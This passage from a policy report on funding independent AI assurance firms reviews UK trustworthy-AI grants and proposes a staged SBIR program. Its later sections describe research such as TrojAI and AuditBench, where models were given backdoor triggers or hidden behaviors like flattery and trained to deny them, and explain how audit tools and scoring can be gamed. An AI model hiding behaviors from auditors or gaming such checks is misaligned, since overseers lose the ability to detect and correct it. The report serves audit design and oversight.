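The more direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer being evaluated pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, large business customers, a regulator-run pool and an industry-wide levy as possible sources. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well each works. The regulator-run pool comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it needn't be expensive for developers. If their combined revenue were a hypothetical $50 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million,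 about three times METR's 2024 donation. But somebody would have to make every developer contribute and decide which evaluators deserved the money.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire their own auditors by the same date.

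## What have governments' staged grants for trustworthy AI produced?

Some of the companies that won these grants have done well, but there is no good evidence that the grants caused their success. The closest precedent is a two-phase competition the UK ran in 2023 and 2024. Only about a third of its larger awards went to companies that check AI, and similar companies have raised plenty of money without an award. These results are all British and don't cover SBIR awards that US agencies may have made for the same kind of work.

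### How the British competition worked

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, opened the competition in December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. First-phase grants paid £25,000 to £50,000 for up to three months of work and could cover all of a project's costs, according to the agency's notice for applicants, *Accelerating trustworthy AI*. Innovate UK's parent body, UKRI, reported 42 first-phase projects in its announcement *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. They shared £2 million, an average of about £48,000 each.

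A company spent this first phase writing a technical report and putting together a consortium. The consortium had to include at least two small businesses that would use the product, a research organization and a large organization. Innovate UK then invited successful consortia to propose a 12-month project costing between £700,000 and £1.2 million. According to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, 21 projects won a total of £19 million in February 2024. The average award was about £905,000.

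If all 21 second-phase projects had completed the first phase, as the rules required, half of the first-phase projects went on to the second. This is close to the usual rate at the US Department of Defense. The announcements don't give the number of second-phase applicants, so it's unclear how selective Innovate UK was.

The first phase of the British grants looks a lot like the Air Force's successful Open awards. Both could lead to a larger award, unlike the European Union's ineffective €50,000 feasibility grants, so the British design had a reasonable chance of working.

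However, it was a weak test of the technology, because a company could reach the second phase with good partners and a sensible plan but no evidence that its method worked. For an assurance firm, such a test shows whether anyone wants its tool but not whether the tool gives correct results.

The second-phase grants were also shared among project partners, so a startup that reports winning £1 million may have received much less itself. The 21 projects supported more than 116 businesses and research organizations, an average of roughly £164,000 each. One £1 million grant, for example, went to a consortium led by the London company Stratiphy that also included two universities, an investment manager, a pensions technology company and a wealth manager, according to BusinessCloud.

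### Most winners were building AI, not checking it

UKRI published only the titles of the 21 projects. Judging by those, seven were developing ways to check AI systems.

| Company | What it proposed |
|---|---|
| Aival | Software that lets hospital staff validate commercial radiology AI at their own site |
| RAIQC | Tools to evaluate medical imaging AI before it goes on sale and monitor it afterwards |
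| Newton's Tree | A "federated" AI monitoring service, which usually means that the data stay at each site |
| Etiq AI | Software for trustworthy AI |
| Holistic AI | A platform for managing AI risks, to help create insurance products |
| nquiringminds | A "bill of materials" for AI, or a list of what a system is made from |
| Wyser | Research on bias in speech recognition |

The other 14 mostly wanted to build AI products that customers would trust. Visualist was making an explainable assistant for interior designers, Direk a recommender system for saving energy, and Stratiphy an investment platform. Some cases are debatable. Algomo, for example, set out to reduce false answers from customer-service AI, a useful safety improvement that probably wouldn't help anyone check another company's system.

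This mix follows from what Innovate UK asked for. The competition aimed to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI, and evaluation was only one of its four themes, alongside data preparation, modelling and deployment, so a developer with a carefully built product qualified as easily as an assurance firm. If the seven received average awards, about £6 million of the £19 million went to assurance. None of the titles mentions dangerous capabilities or frontier models, which is unsurprising for a competition written in 2022.

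### What became of three assurance firms

Holistic AI, Etiq AI and Aival have since gone in quite different directions.

Holistic AI, which two researchers started at University College London, seems to have grown the most. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment in the company on March 18, 2024, about six weeks after the second-phase award. Preqin's *Holistic AI Inc*, an entry in a commercial database, lists another $35 million that May but doesn't name the investors, so the figure may be unreliable. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company claimed Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users. It gives the company's headquarters as California, though the company still lists a London office.

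The second-phase work can't have persuaded Mozilla to invest, because the 12-month project had barely begun. The award itself might have reassured Mozilla, or the first phase might have helped. But investors often take months to agree a deal, so the talks could easily have started before the award.

Holistic AI's customer cases also include an audit under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Evaluators of frontier models mostly have no similar law to bring them customers.

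Etiq AI raised €900,000 in 2025, less than the £1 million grant it had received from Innovate UK, according to Business Forum's *Etiq AI raises €900,000 in GapMinder-led round* (2025). That March it had launched a "data science copilot", which BusinessCloud describes as a platform for testing and debugging machine learning models. The software recommends tests and fixes to developers. This may well make AI more reliable, but developers use it to check their own work, so selling it doesn't make Etiq a third-party assurer.

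Aival has stayed closest to independent checking. Bridgehead Communications, a public relations firm, says in a directory of medical technology companies that hospitals use Aival's software to test other companies' imaging AI on the hospitals' own data and to monitor it once it is in use. In October 2025 the trade publication Digital Health ran a story about University Hospitals of Leicester evaluating the safety of AI software, and the news aggregator Mediformatica lists that story under Aival's name. The listing doesn't show whether Leicester paid for Aival's software, and a hospital trial can end without a sale.

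These three companies have probably done better than the average winner, since a startup that closes or gives up on assurance may leave little public record.

### Why later success doesn't show that the grants worked

Even a complete history of all 21 companies wouldn't show what they would have done without the money. Innovate UK tried to pick good companies, and the market was booming. British companies that mainly sell AI raised £2.9 billion in 2024, more than in the previous peak year, according to Digital Catapult's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). Geordie AI, a London company that sells security and governance for AI agents and wasn't among the 21 winners, raised $30 million in May 2026 at a valuation of about $180 million, according to Kahn's *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* (2026).

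Digital Catapult's report covers BridgeAI, the wider program that included the competition and that Digital Catapult helps to run. The report's headline figures measure activity, including £74.6 million in grants and more than 820 funded projects. The project count appears to be a mistake, because the page on grants gives 417 projects and 824 supported organizations. According to the report, 93% of the startups in BridgeAI's accelerators were still growing and operating, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar startups survived without an accelerator.

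Innovate UK has a much better evaluation of another program, Smart Grants, which funds research by small companies in any field. Barrett (2026), in *Smart Grants Programme Final Impact Evaluation*, compared grant winners with applicants that scored well but were declined. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = (*W*₁ − *W*₀) − (*D*₁ − *D*₀).

*W*₀ and *W*₁ are the winners' average outcomes before and after the award, and *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the same averages for the declined companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that winners' average total fundraising rises from £1 million to £3 million, while declined companies' rises from £1 million to £2.8 million. The grant then accounts for only £200,000 of the winners' £2 million increase.

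Smart Grant winners raised £3.6 billion in equity after their awards, but Barrett estimates that only £298 million to £358 million of this, less than a tenth, depended on the grants. Innovate UK had paid out about £449 million in these grants by December 2025. Winners therefore raised about £8 for each pound of grant, but by Barrett's estimate only roughly 66p to 80p of that depended on the grant.

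Survival figures would also be misleading without a comparison. By the autumn of 2025, 35% of the funded companies had stopped trading, as had 31% of the declined companies. These figures don't adjust for differences between the groups, so they don't show that grants made companies more likely to close, but they give no sign that grants helped companies survive.

Barrett still judges Smart Grants favorably overall. The grants raised companies' annual research spending by 7% and their turnover by 6%, and the extra research spending continued for at least three years after projects ended. The method assumes that, without the grants, winners and declined companies would have changed by similar amounts. This is a stronger assumption than is needed to compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. As a check, Barrett compared early winners with companies that won later, since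 both had passed the same kind of review.

The Smart Grants average of a tenth can't be used to work out exactly how much of Holistic AI's funding was due to its grant. It is an average across many companies and technologies, although about 41% of the winners surveyed were working on AI or other advanced computing. But we would need strong evidence to credit the trustworthy AI grants with most of what their winners later raised.

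UKRI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the 21 awards. Its contract notice *PS23300* shows that it commissioned an evaluation of the whole Technology Missions Fund, which paid for the awards. That evaluation is meant to assess the fund's overall impact, so it may not give separate results for this competition. UKRI is also paying Frontier Economics £499,060 to evaluate AI investments by its engineering and physical sciences council (UKRI, 2025). The final results are due in 2029–30, and the contract doesn't mention Innovate UK's grants to companies.

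The 21 first-phase projects that didn't get a second award are an obvious comparison group. The UK Space Agency planned to use such a group for another two-phase fund. But the AI competition funded too few projects for this comparison to show much. If half of the second-phase winners later raised private money, compared with 30% of the others, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Even an effect twice as large as the one Howell found for Department of Energy grants could therefore be due to chance. Comparing only the assurance firms would be even less reliable.

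### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

In September 2025, the UK government promised an £11 million AI assurance fund, with a first round opening in spring 2026. The fund is meant to support new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI systems. This work is much closer to what frontier evaluators do than the 2022 competition's projects were. The fund would pay for about 12 projects at the average size of that competition's second-phase awards.

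It's unclear whether the first round opened on time. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies last updated on July 28, lists the fund as active but gives no opening date, competition or winners. The entry isn't fully reliable, since it gives the fund's starting year as 2023, two years before the government announced it. The fund may have made awards that the database missed, but it has no results to judge it by yet.

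The government's plan mentions rounds but doesn't specify whether a company that does well in one would get a larger award in the next. Without that link, the fund would be a series of separate competitions rather than staged funding.

Innovate UK still uses two phases in other competitions, such as *Frontier AI Discovery*, which offered at least £2.5 million in 2026 for feasibility studies, to be followed by projects of £5 million to £10 million. But this money is for building frontier AI, and the planned second-phase projects are several times larger than those in the trustworthy AI competition. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* includes assurance among its six focus areas, but it pays for creating assets such as equipment and infrastructure, not for a company's ordinary running costs.

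Another 2026 competition, Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, pays for tests directly, in a single stage. Innovate UK offered £4.5 million for projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 each, and warned applicants that they might have only a 10% chance of success. Winners must publish a benchmark that outsiders can run, including a sample of the data, but they can keep the full dataset and charge for licenses to it.

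This arrangement could let an assurance firm publish a test and still earn money from it. The arrangement might not suit every kind of test, since a developer could train its model to do well on the public part. The competition covers only health, life sciences and advanced materials, so most of the benchmarks will probably measure how well AI performs tasks like discovering drugs rather than how safe it is.

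## How would a staged program for AI assurance firms work?

A staged program would pay a few dozen small firms to try new ways of testing AI systems, then give much more money to those whose methods worked. No government appears to run one, although published proposals and a few existing awards include most of its parts. The main difficulty is designing the test that decides which firms advance to the next stage. With a good test, the program would cost less than half as much per good firm as funding every firm in full, but the obvious tests are all fairly easy to game.

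### Published proposals

The closest proposal is *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024). It recommends that the UK government spend £10 million on seed grants for assurance technology and give the researchers free use of public computers. Another £50 million would go to prizes, milestone payments and advance commitments to buy, all of which pay only for results. One example is a £10 million prize for a way to prove facts about a model, such as that its training data contained nothing sensitive, without revealing private information.

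This proposal isn't quite staged funding, because winning a seed grant wouldn't put a firm in line for larger sums. A prize also pays only after the work is done, so a four-person company would first have to find the money to do it. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways concede that they can't guarantee small firms would win. Their case for grants doesn't depend on the forecast they cite that the world market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would mean more than doubling every year for seven years.

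Kraprayoon (2025) made a similar proposal for the United States in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and NSF would lead a consortium to which AI companies contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, the companies would get early use of the results and full commercial rights to them. This is a serious attempt to solve the problem of access to models, which grants alone can't solve, but it would also give developers a say in research on how to test their models.

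The US Commerce Department has also supported the general idea. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favors federal help for independent auditors, including system access, prizes, datasets and computing, but does not specify what should come first.

Britain may have committed most of its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to a public laboratory. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory announced that it would run a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it called a cornerstone of the fund. According to its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), DSIT awarded the four-year contract without competition for £10.5 million before tax. DSIT doesn't state that this money comes from the fund. If it does come from the fund, only about £500,000 remains for the pilots and prototypes that the fund was also meant to support. The contract's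 performance targets count research outputs, projects and events, and none measures whether a tool works. But the centre is also meant to help companies validate their products, so it could be useful for judging them in a staged program.

### Two SBIR topics that come close

US agencies have already used SBIR for narrow pieces of assurance work. The National Cancer Institute's 2022 topic *Software to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Medical Devices in Oncology Settings* offered three to five firms up to $400,000 each for Phase I and up to $2 million for Phase II. By the end of Phase I, a firm had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for getting its software officially qualified. Device makers can use a qualified tool in their applications without the FDA re-evaluating it each time.

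This is a decent gate, because the FDA has its own reasons to care whether the tool works and doesn't depend on the firm. However, the Phase I plan only describes how the firm will collect evidence. The FDA doesn't judge that evidence until the end of Phase II, after the government has spent most of the money.

In September 2026, DARPA published a topic for a simulated market in which AI agents trade with each other, to see whether the agents deceive, collaborate or show hidden biases. Phase I has fixed payments at months 2, 6, 9 and 12. The last payment requires the market to exceed 90% "allocative efficiency", roughly the share of possible gains from trade that the traders obtain.

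That target is precise, but it is the wrong one for assurance because it measures how well the market runs. A firm could probably reach it by choosing a simple market in which almost any trader does well. The firm must also build software that detects bias, but no Phase I payment depends on that software finding a bias that someone else planted.

### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration that nobody has proposed in this form. A US agency would make 40 Phase I awards of $305,000 each, the current maximum at NSF, and about 12 Phase II awards of $2 million each. The Phase II amount is close to SBIR's usual ceiling but above NSF's own limit of $1.25 million. The awards would total $36.2 million, about 17% of what NSF expects to spend on SBIR and STTR awards under its current call.

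The agency names a problem and lets firms choose the method, much as the Department of Energy does. One suitable problem is finding behavior that a model's developer didn't intend or didn't disclose. A fully Open topic on "AI assurance" would attract many sellers of firewalls and compliance software, who can often find investors without a grant. NSF doesn't solicit specific technologies, so this program fits better at an agency that writes topics, such as DARPA.

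A Phase I award would pay for about two people for nine months, at $200,000 a year each with overheads. That's enough to check one claim, such as that a deception test works on open-weight models the firm has never seen. The program should provide computing time separately, because renting it could use up much of the award. As a precedent, the UK government has given six startups time on national supercomputers.

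Phase I firms can work on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Phase II firms need frontier models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Before it makes any Phase I awards, the agency should therefore get at least two developers to promise in writing that firms that pass the gate can test a named model on stated terms. If no developer signs, the agency learns this before it has spent anything and can limit the program to open-weight models.

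It's less clear how deep the access has to be. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research finding that querying a model from outside is not enough for many rigorous audits, but DARPA requires its market to work with queries and outputs alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent searching models for hidden behaviors did best with tools that only query the model, not with tools that examine its internals. The agreements could start with queries and add deeper access for firms that show they need it.

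The contracts should include some conditions to protect firms' independence. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems used in the Global South, advises funders to secure the right to publish before there are any findings to suppress. A developer could have 60 days to point out security problems in a draft, but could not veto publication. Firms would disclose each year how much of their income comes from each developer. If a frontier developer bought a firm during Phase II, the remaining grant payments would stop and other evaluators could keep using the firm's test. Investors won't like that last condition, and it may deter some good firms from applying. All these conditions expire with the award, so they can't replace something like Gujarat's central payment pool.

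A letter of interest is weak evidence that a firm has found its first customer, because it takes little effort to write. Even a small paid trial is much stronger evidence. NCI told applicants that neither it nor the FDA would buy their software, but FDA qualification gave device makers a reason to buy it. Nothing similar exists for frontier AI, and a purchase commitment from an agency would be the simplest substitute. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require accredited auditors in some of their procurement. Passing this program's gate could count towards accreditation.

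DARPA expects strong demand from AI companies that face lawsuits over their systems' influence on users. It may be right, but a defendant wants a test that makes its product look harmless. NSF offers a supplement of up to $500,000 that matches money a Phase II company raises from investors or customers. An assurance program could do the same but match only sales to customers who didn't build the system being tested. NSF also launched a $20 million pilot in September 2026 that it says will test commercialization funding and mentoring for small firms. The pilot is too new to have shown whether these help.

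### Planting flaws in a test model

A gate between stages works best when someone other than the firm knows the right answer. The most direct way to arrange this is to plant flaws in some models, mix those models with clean ones, and see which flaws the firm's tool can find.

US intelligence agencies have done this on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built 19,264 models, about half of them with a "trojan", a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Research teams submitted detection software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on models the teams had never seen. The test computers were cut off from the internet, so the teams couldn't look up the answers or adjust their results by hand.

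Even so, Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the training data or to the features of a particular round. In one round on language models, four teams had perfect scores. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on models whose trojans worked less reliably, the results fell, in the worst case to roughly random guessing. This second test had only 12 models, and in an earlier round most detectors lost very little when the trojans became less reliable. But it shows that a detector with a perfect score can fail under different conditions.

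AuditBench has the same problem with behaviors closer to what an assurance firm would look for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent using ordinary chat found the behavior 35.5% of the time, and the best tool raised this to 58%. The best tool reached 87% on models trained on documents describing the behavior, when they had the weaker training against confessing. Its advantage was modest on models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when these also had the stronger training against confessing. A firm that knew how the agency planted its flaws could build a tool for that method and pass easily.

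A firm could also exploit the scoring. Each investigation in AuditBench ends with ten guesses, and one correct guess counts as a success. The 14 behaviors are public and equally common, so a tool that ignored the model and always guessed the same ten behaviors would succeed 71% of the time, more often than any real tool.

Small tests also let firms pass by luck. Suppose a firm must correctly classify at least 9 of 12 models as flawed or clean. A firm that guessed by tossing a coin would pass about 7% of the time, so about two of 30 such firms would pass. If each could submit five times and keep its best result, nine or ten would pass. With 48 models and the same 75% pass mark, a firm that guessed would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

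The agency should keep the flaws secret, plant them in several ways (including one that no firm has seen), use dozens of new models each round and allow one or two submissions. It should also penalize false alarms, but somebody has to review disputed cases. Reese and colleagues found that supposedly clean models sometimes had accidental weaknesses that looked just like trojans, so a firm that reports one may have found a real flaw.

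Even a well-run test covers only the flaws that people thought to plant, so a tool could pass and still miss a flaw that arises on its own in a frontier model.

### Reproducing results and comparing tools

A second team could instead repeat the firm's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This catches invented results and methods that work only when their inventors use them. A firm could game the check by recommending a friendly team, or by writing instructions so narrow that anyone following them would repeat its mistakes. The agency should choose the team, pay it the same whether or not it confirms the firm's findings, and give it the written method and some new models, but not the firm's results. If two competent teams get different results, the method isn't ready to sell.

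A blind comparison tests whether a new tool is better than what customers can already get. Both tools examine the same models, and judges read the findings without knowing which tool produced them. The easiest way to cheat is to configure the rival tool badly. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to configuration changes, so the rival's maker should configure its own tool. A firm might also win just because its tool runs on a newer AI model than the rival's, so both tools should use the same underlying model.

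Choosing tools by their average score can also exclude some that find what the others miss, so an agency with 12 Phase II awards could reserve a few for them. Petri, an existing tool that tests models through long conversations, slightly lowered the AuditBench agent's overall success rate. But it helped the agent spot excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without it. In the trojan program, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

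The agency should screen firms mainly by whether they find planted flaws, because those are the only cases where it knows the right answer. A second team could then check the dozen or so firms that pass, which wouldn't cost much. SBIR rules make Phase II a competition, so the agency would have to tell applicants in advance how much these results count.

### What a gate saves with 40 firms

Suppose ten of the 40 firms are good, meaning they could produce a test worth having. Funding all 40 through both phases costs $92.2 million, or $9.2 million per good firm. If a gate between the phases lets through 12 firms and nine of them are good, the total falls to $36.2 million, or $4.0 million per good firm.

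| What happens after Phase I | Total cost | Good firms that finish Phase II | Cost per good firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 firms continue | $92.2 million | 10 | $9.2 million |
| A good gate passes 12 | $36.2 million | 9 | $4.0 million |
| A mediocre gate passes 12 | $36.2 million | 6 | $6.0 million |
| A random gate passes 12 | $36.2 million | 3 | $12.1 million |
| A good gate passes 12, then five good firms leave | $26.2 million | 4 | $6.6 million |

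Staging costs less per good firm than funding everyone only if at least four of the 12 firms that pass the gate are good. Four good firms would cost $9.1 million each, and three would cost $12.1 million each. Picking 12 firms at random would yield about three good ones, so the gate only has to do slightly better than chance, which is encouraging because most gates are easy to game. But cost per good firm leaves out the value of the good firms that the gate rejects. A gate that passed four good firms would reject six, and if each of those would have produced something worth $20 million, the $120 million loss would be far bigger than the savings.

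The agency can afford to spend a lot on the gate. If an extra $10 million for better test models and more referees turned the mediocre gate into the good one, the cost per good firm would fall from $6.0 million to $5.1 million, even after counting the extra $10 million.

The cost per good firm rises if the best firms leave for venture money before Phase II, as many Department of Energy winners seem to have done. Suppose five of the nine good firms that passed the gate leave. The agency then funds seven firms, of which four are good, at $6.6 million per good firm. That's still much less than the $16.4 million each remaining good firm would cost if the same five left a program with no gate. The agency shouldn't fill the five empty places from the 28 firms that failed, because only one of those is good and the cost per good firm would rise to between $7.2 million and $9.1 million.

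Whether the departures are a loss depends on what the five firms do next. If they keep selling independent tests, the program will have helped nine good firms for $2.9 million each, although some might have found investors without it. If they switch to selling firewalls or join a developer, the public will have paid for their first prototypes and got little assurance in return. The agency should track all five, because otherwise it will judge the program only by the firms that stayed.

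### Can the awards keep up with AI?

A nine-month Phase I and a two-year Phase II take 33 months, even with no gap between them. AI systems can improve greatly in a quarter of that time. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which AI systems must work out unfamiliar environments, and the best models scored under 1% on the standard setup. That November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A firm that had won a Phase I award in March to build a similar test could have found that test largely solved before the award ended.

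There would also be a gap in funding between phases. At NSF, a company can apply for Phase II no earlier than six months after its Phase I starts, and there are three deadlines a year. If its nine-month Phase I award began on January 1, 2027, it could apply on July 7 with two-thirds of the work done. If it did not apply then, it would finish in September, apply in November and wait for the reviews without award money.

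Some assurance work goes out of date more slowly. A method for finding hidden behavior can be used on each new model, while a set of hard questions loses its value once models can answer them. But these methods also become less effective over time. Reese and colleagues found that searching a model's parameters for trojans worked less well as models grew, and that model size was increasing faster than the defenses were improving. The largest models they tested had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than many models in use.

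Shorter stages would help. Innovate UK's *AI Champions*, a 2026 program for companies building frontier AI, has a first phase of three to six months and a planned second phase of up to 12 months. Companies end the first phase by reporting quantified results against criteria set in advance. But Innovate UK opened the program before the government had approved money for the later phases, so its winners may also have to wait. NSF's Fast-Track option covers both phases with one application, can take as little as 24 months, and provides up to about $1.56 million.

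The gate should also test tools on models released after Phase I began, so that tools that work only on older models fail. DARPA requires its Phase II firms to discuss in their final report how advances in AI affect their evaluation. This is sensible, but the report comes in month 24, which is late to find out that a test is obsolete. An agency could ask for this discussion before every payment and let firms change their targets when advances have undermined their evaluation.

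For the 40-firm program, a six-month Phase I and a one-year Phase II with quarterly payments would probably work better than the usual schedule. Some firms would need longer, and the agency could extend their awards if their tools still worked on the newest models.

### What nonprofits could do

Some of the best evaluators, including METR and Transluce, are nonprofits and could take part only as the research partner in an STTR project. At NSF, an employee of the company must lead the project, and METR would be a subcontractor to a startup that might know much less than METR does. NSF also expects to make only about 50 Phase I and ten Phase II STTR awards a year.

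The agency might do better to hire these organizations as referees. They could plant the flaws, repeat the firms' experiments and review disputed results, and they wouldn't be competing for a Phase II award. The agency would pay them under ordinary contracts, outside the SBIR awards. Because the field is small, the agency would need a strict rule barring partners in a project from judging its rivals.

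This wouldn't pay for the nonprofits' own research. If the government most wants to fund that research, it should use ordinary research grants or something like Kraprayoon's consortium, rather than adapt a small-business program.

### How the program could measure its own effect

Suppose 100 firms apply for the 40 Phase I awards. Reviewers can probably recognize some excellent and some hopeless proposals, but they probably can't tell the 35th best from the 45th. The agency could fund the best 20, reject the weakest 40 and draw lots among the 40 in between for the remaining 20 awards. Any later difference between the lottery's winners and losers, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the award.

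If the agency doesn't want a lottery, it could rank every applicant and keep the records of those it rejects. Researchers could then repeat Howell's comparison of firms just above and below the cutoff. They would have to account for the effect of rank, so they'd need more firms than with a lottery for an equally precise estimate.

One round is too small to measure an effect on venture funding. If, as at the Department of Energy, 10% of the lottery's losers and 19% of its winners later raised venture capital, the nine-point gap would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The agency would need about 240 firms in each group for a good chance of detecting the gap, which would take 12 rounds.

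The agency could measure the award's effect sooner with the planted-flaw test. It could invite the lottery's losers to take the test alongside the winners and pay them, say, $10,000 each, which would cost less in total than one Phase I award. If scores within each group typically vary by about 15 points, the agency could estimate the effect to within about nine points after one round and about five after three. Losers that had given up wouldn't take the test, so the agency would have to report how many were missing. It should also check later whether higher scores led to sales.

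The agency needs to check whether the gate works. In each round, it could fund one or two firms chosen at random from those that failed. If, after several rounds, these firms did as well in Phase II as those that passed, the gate would be worthless. The check would cost $2 million per firm, but relying on a worthless gate would cost more.

The agency should settle these rules before the first call opens, because it can't add a lottery after choosing the winners. NSF would also have to change how it breaks ties, since it may now favor institutions with lower indirect costs when proposals are otherwise equal.
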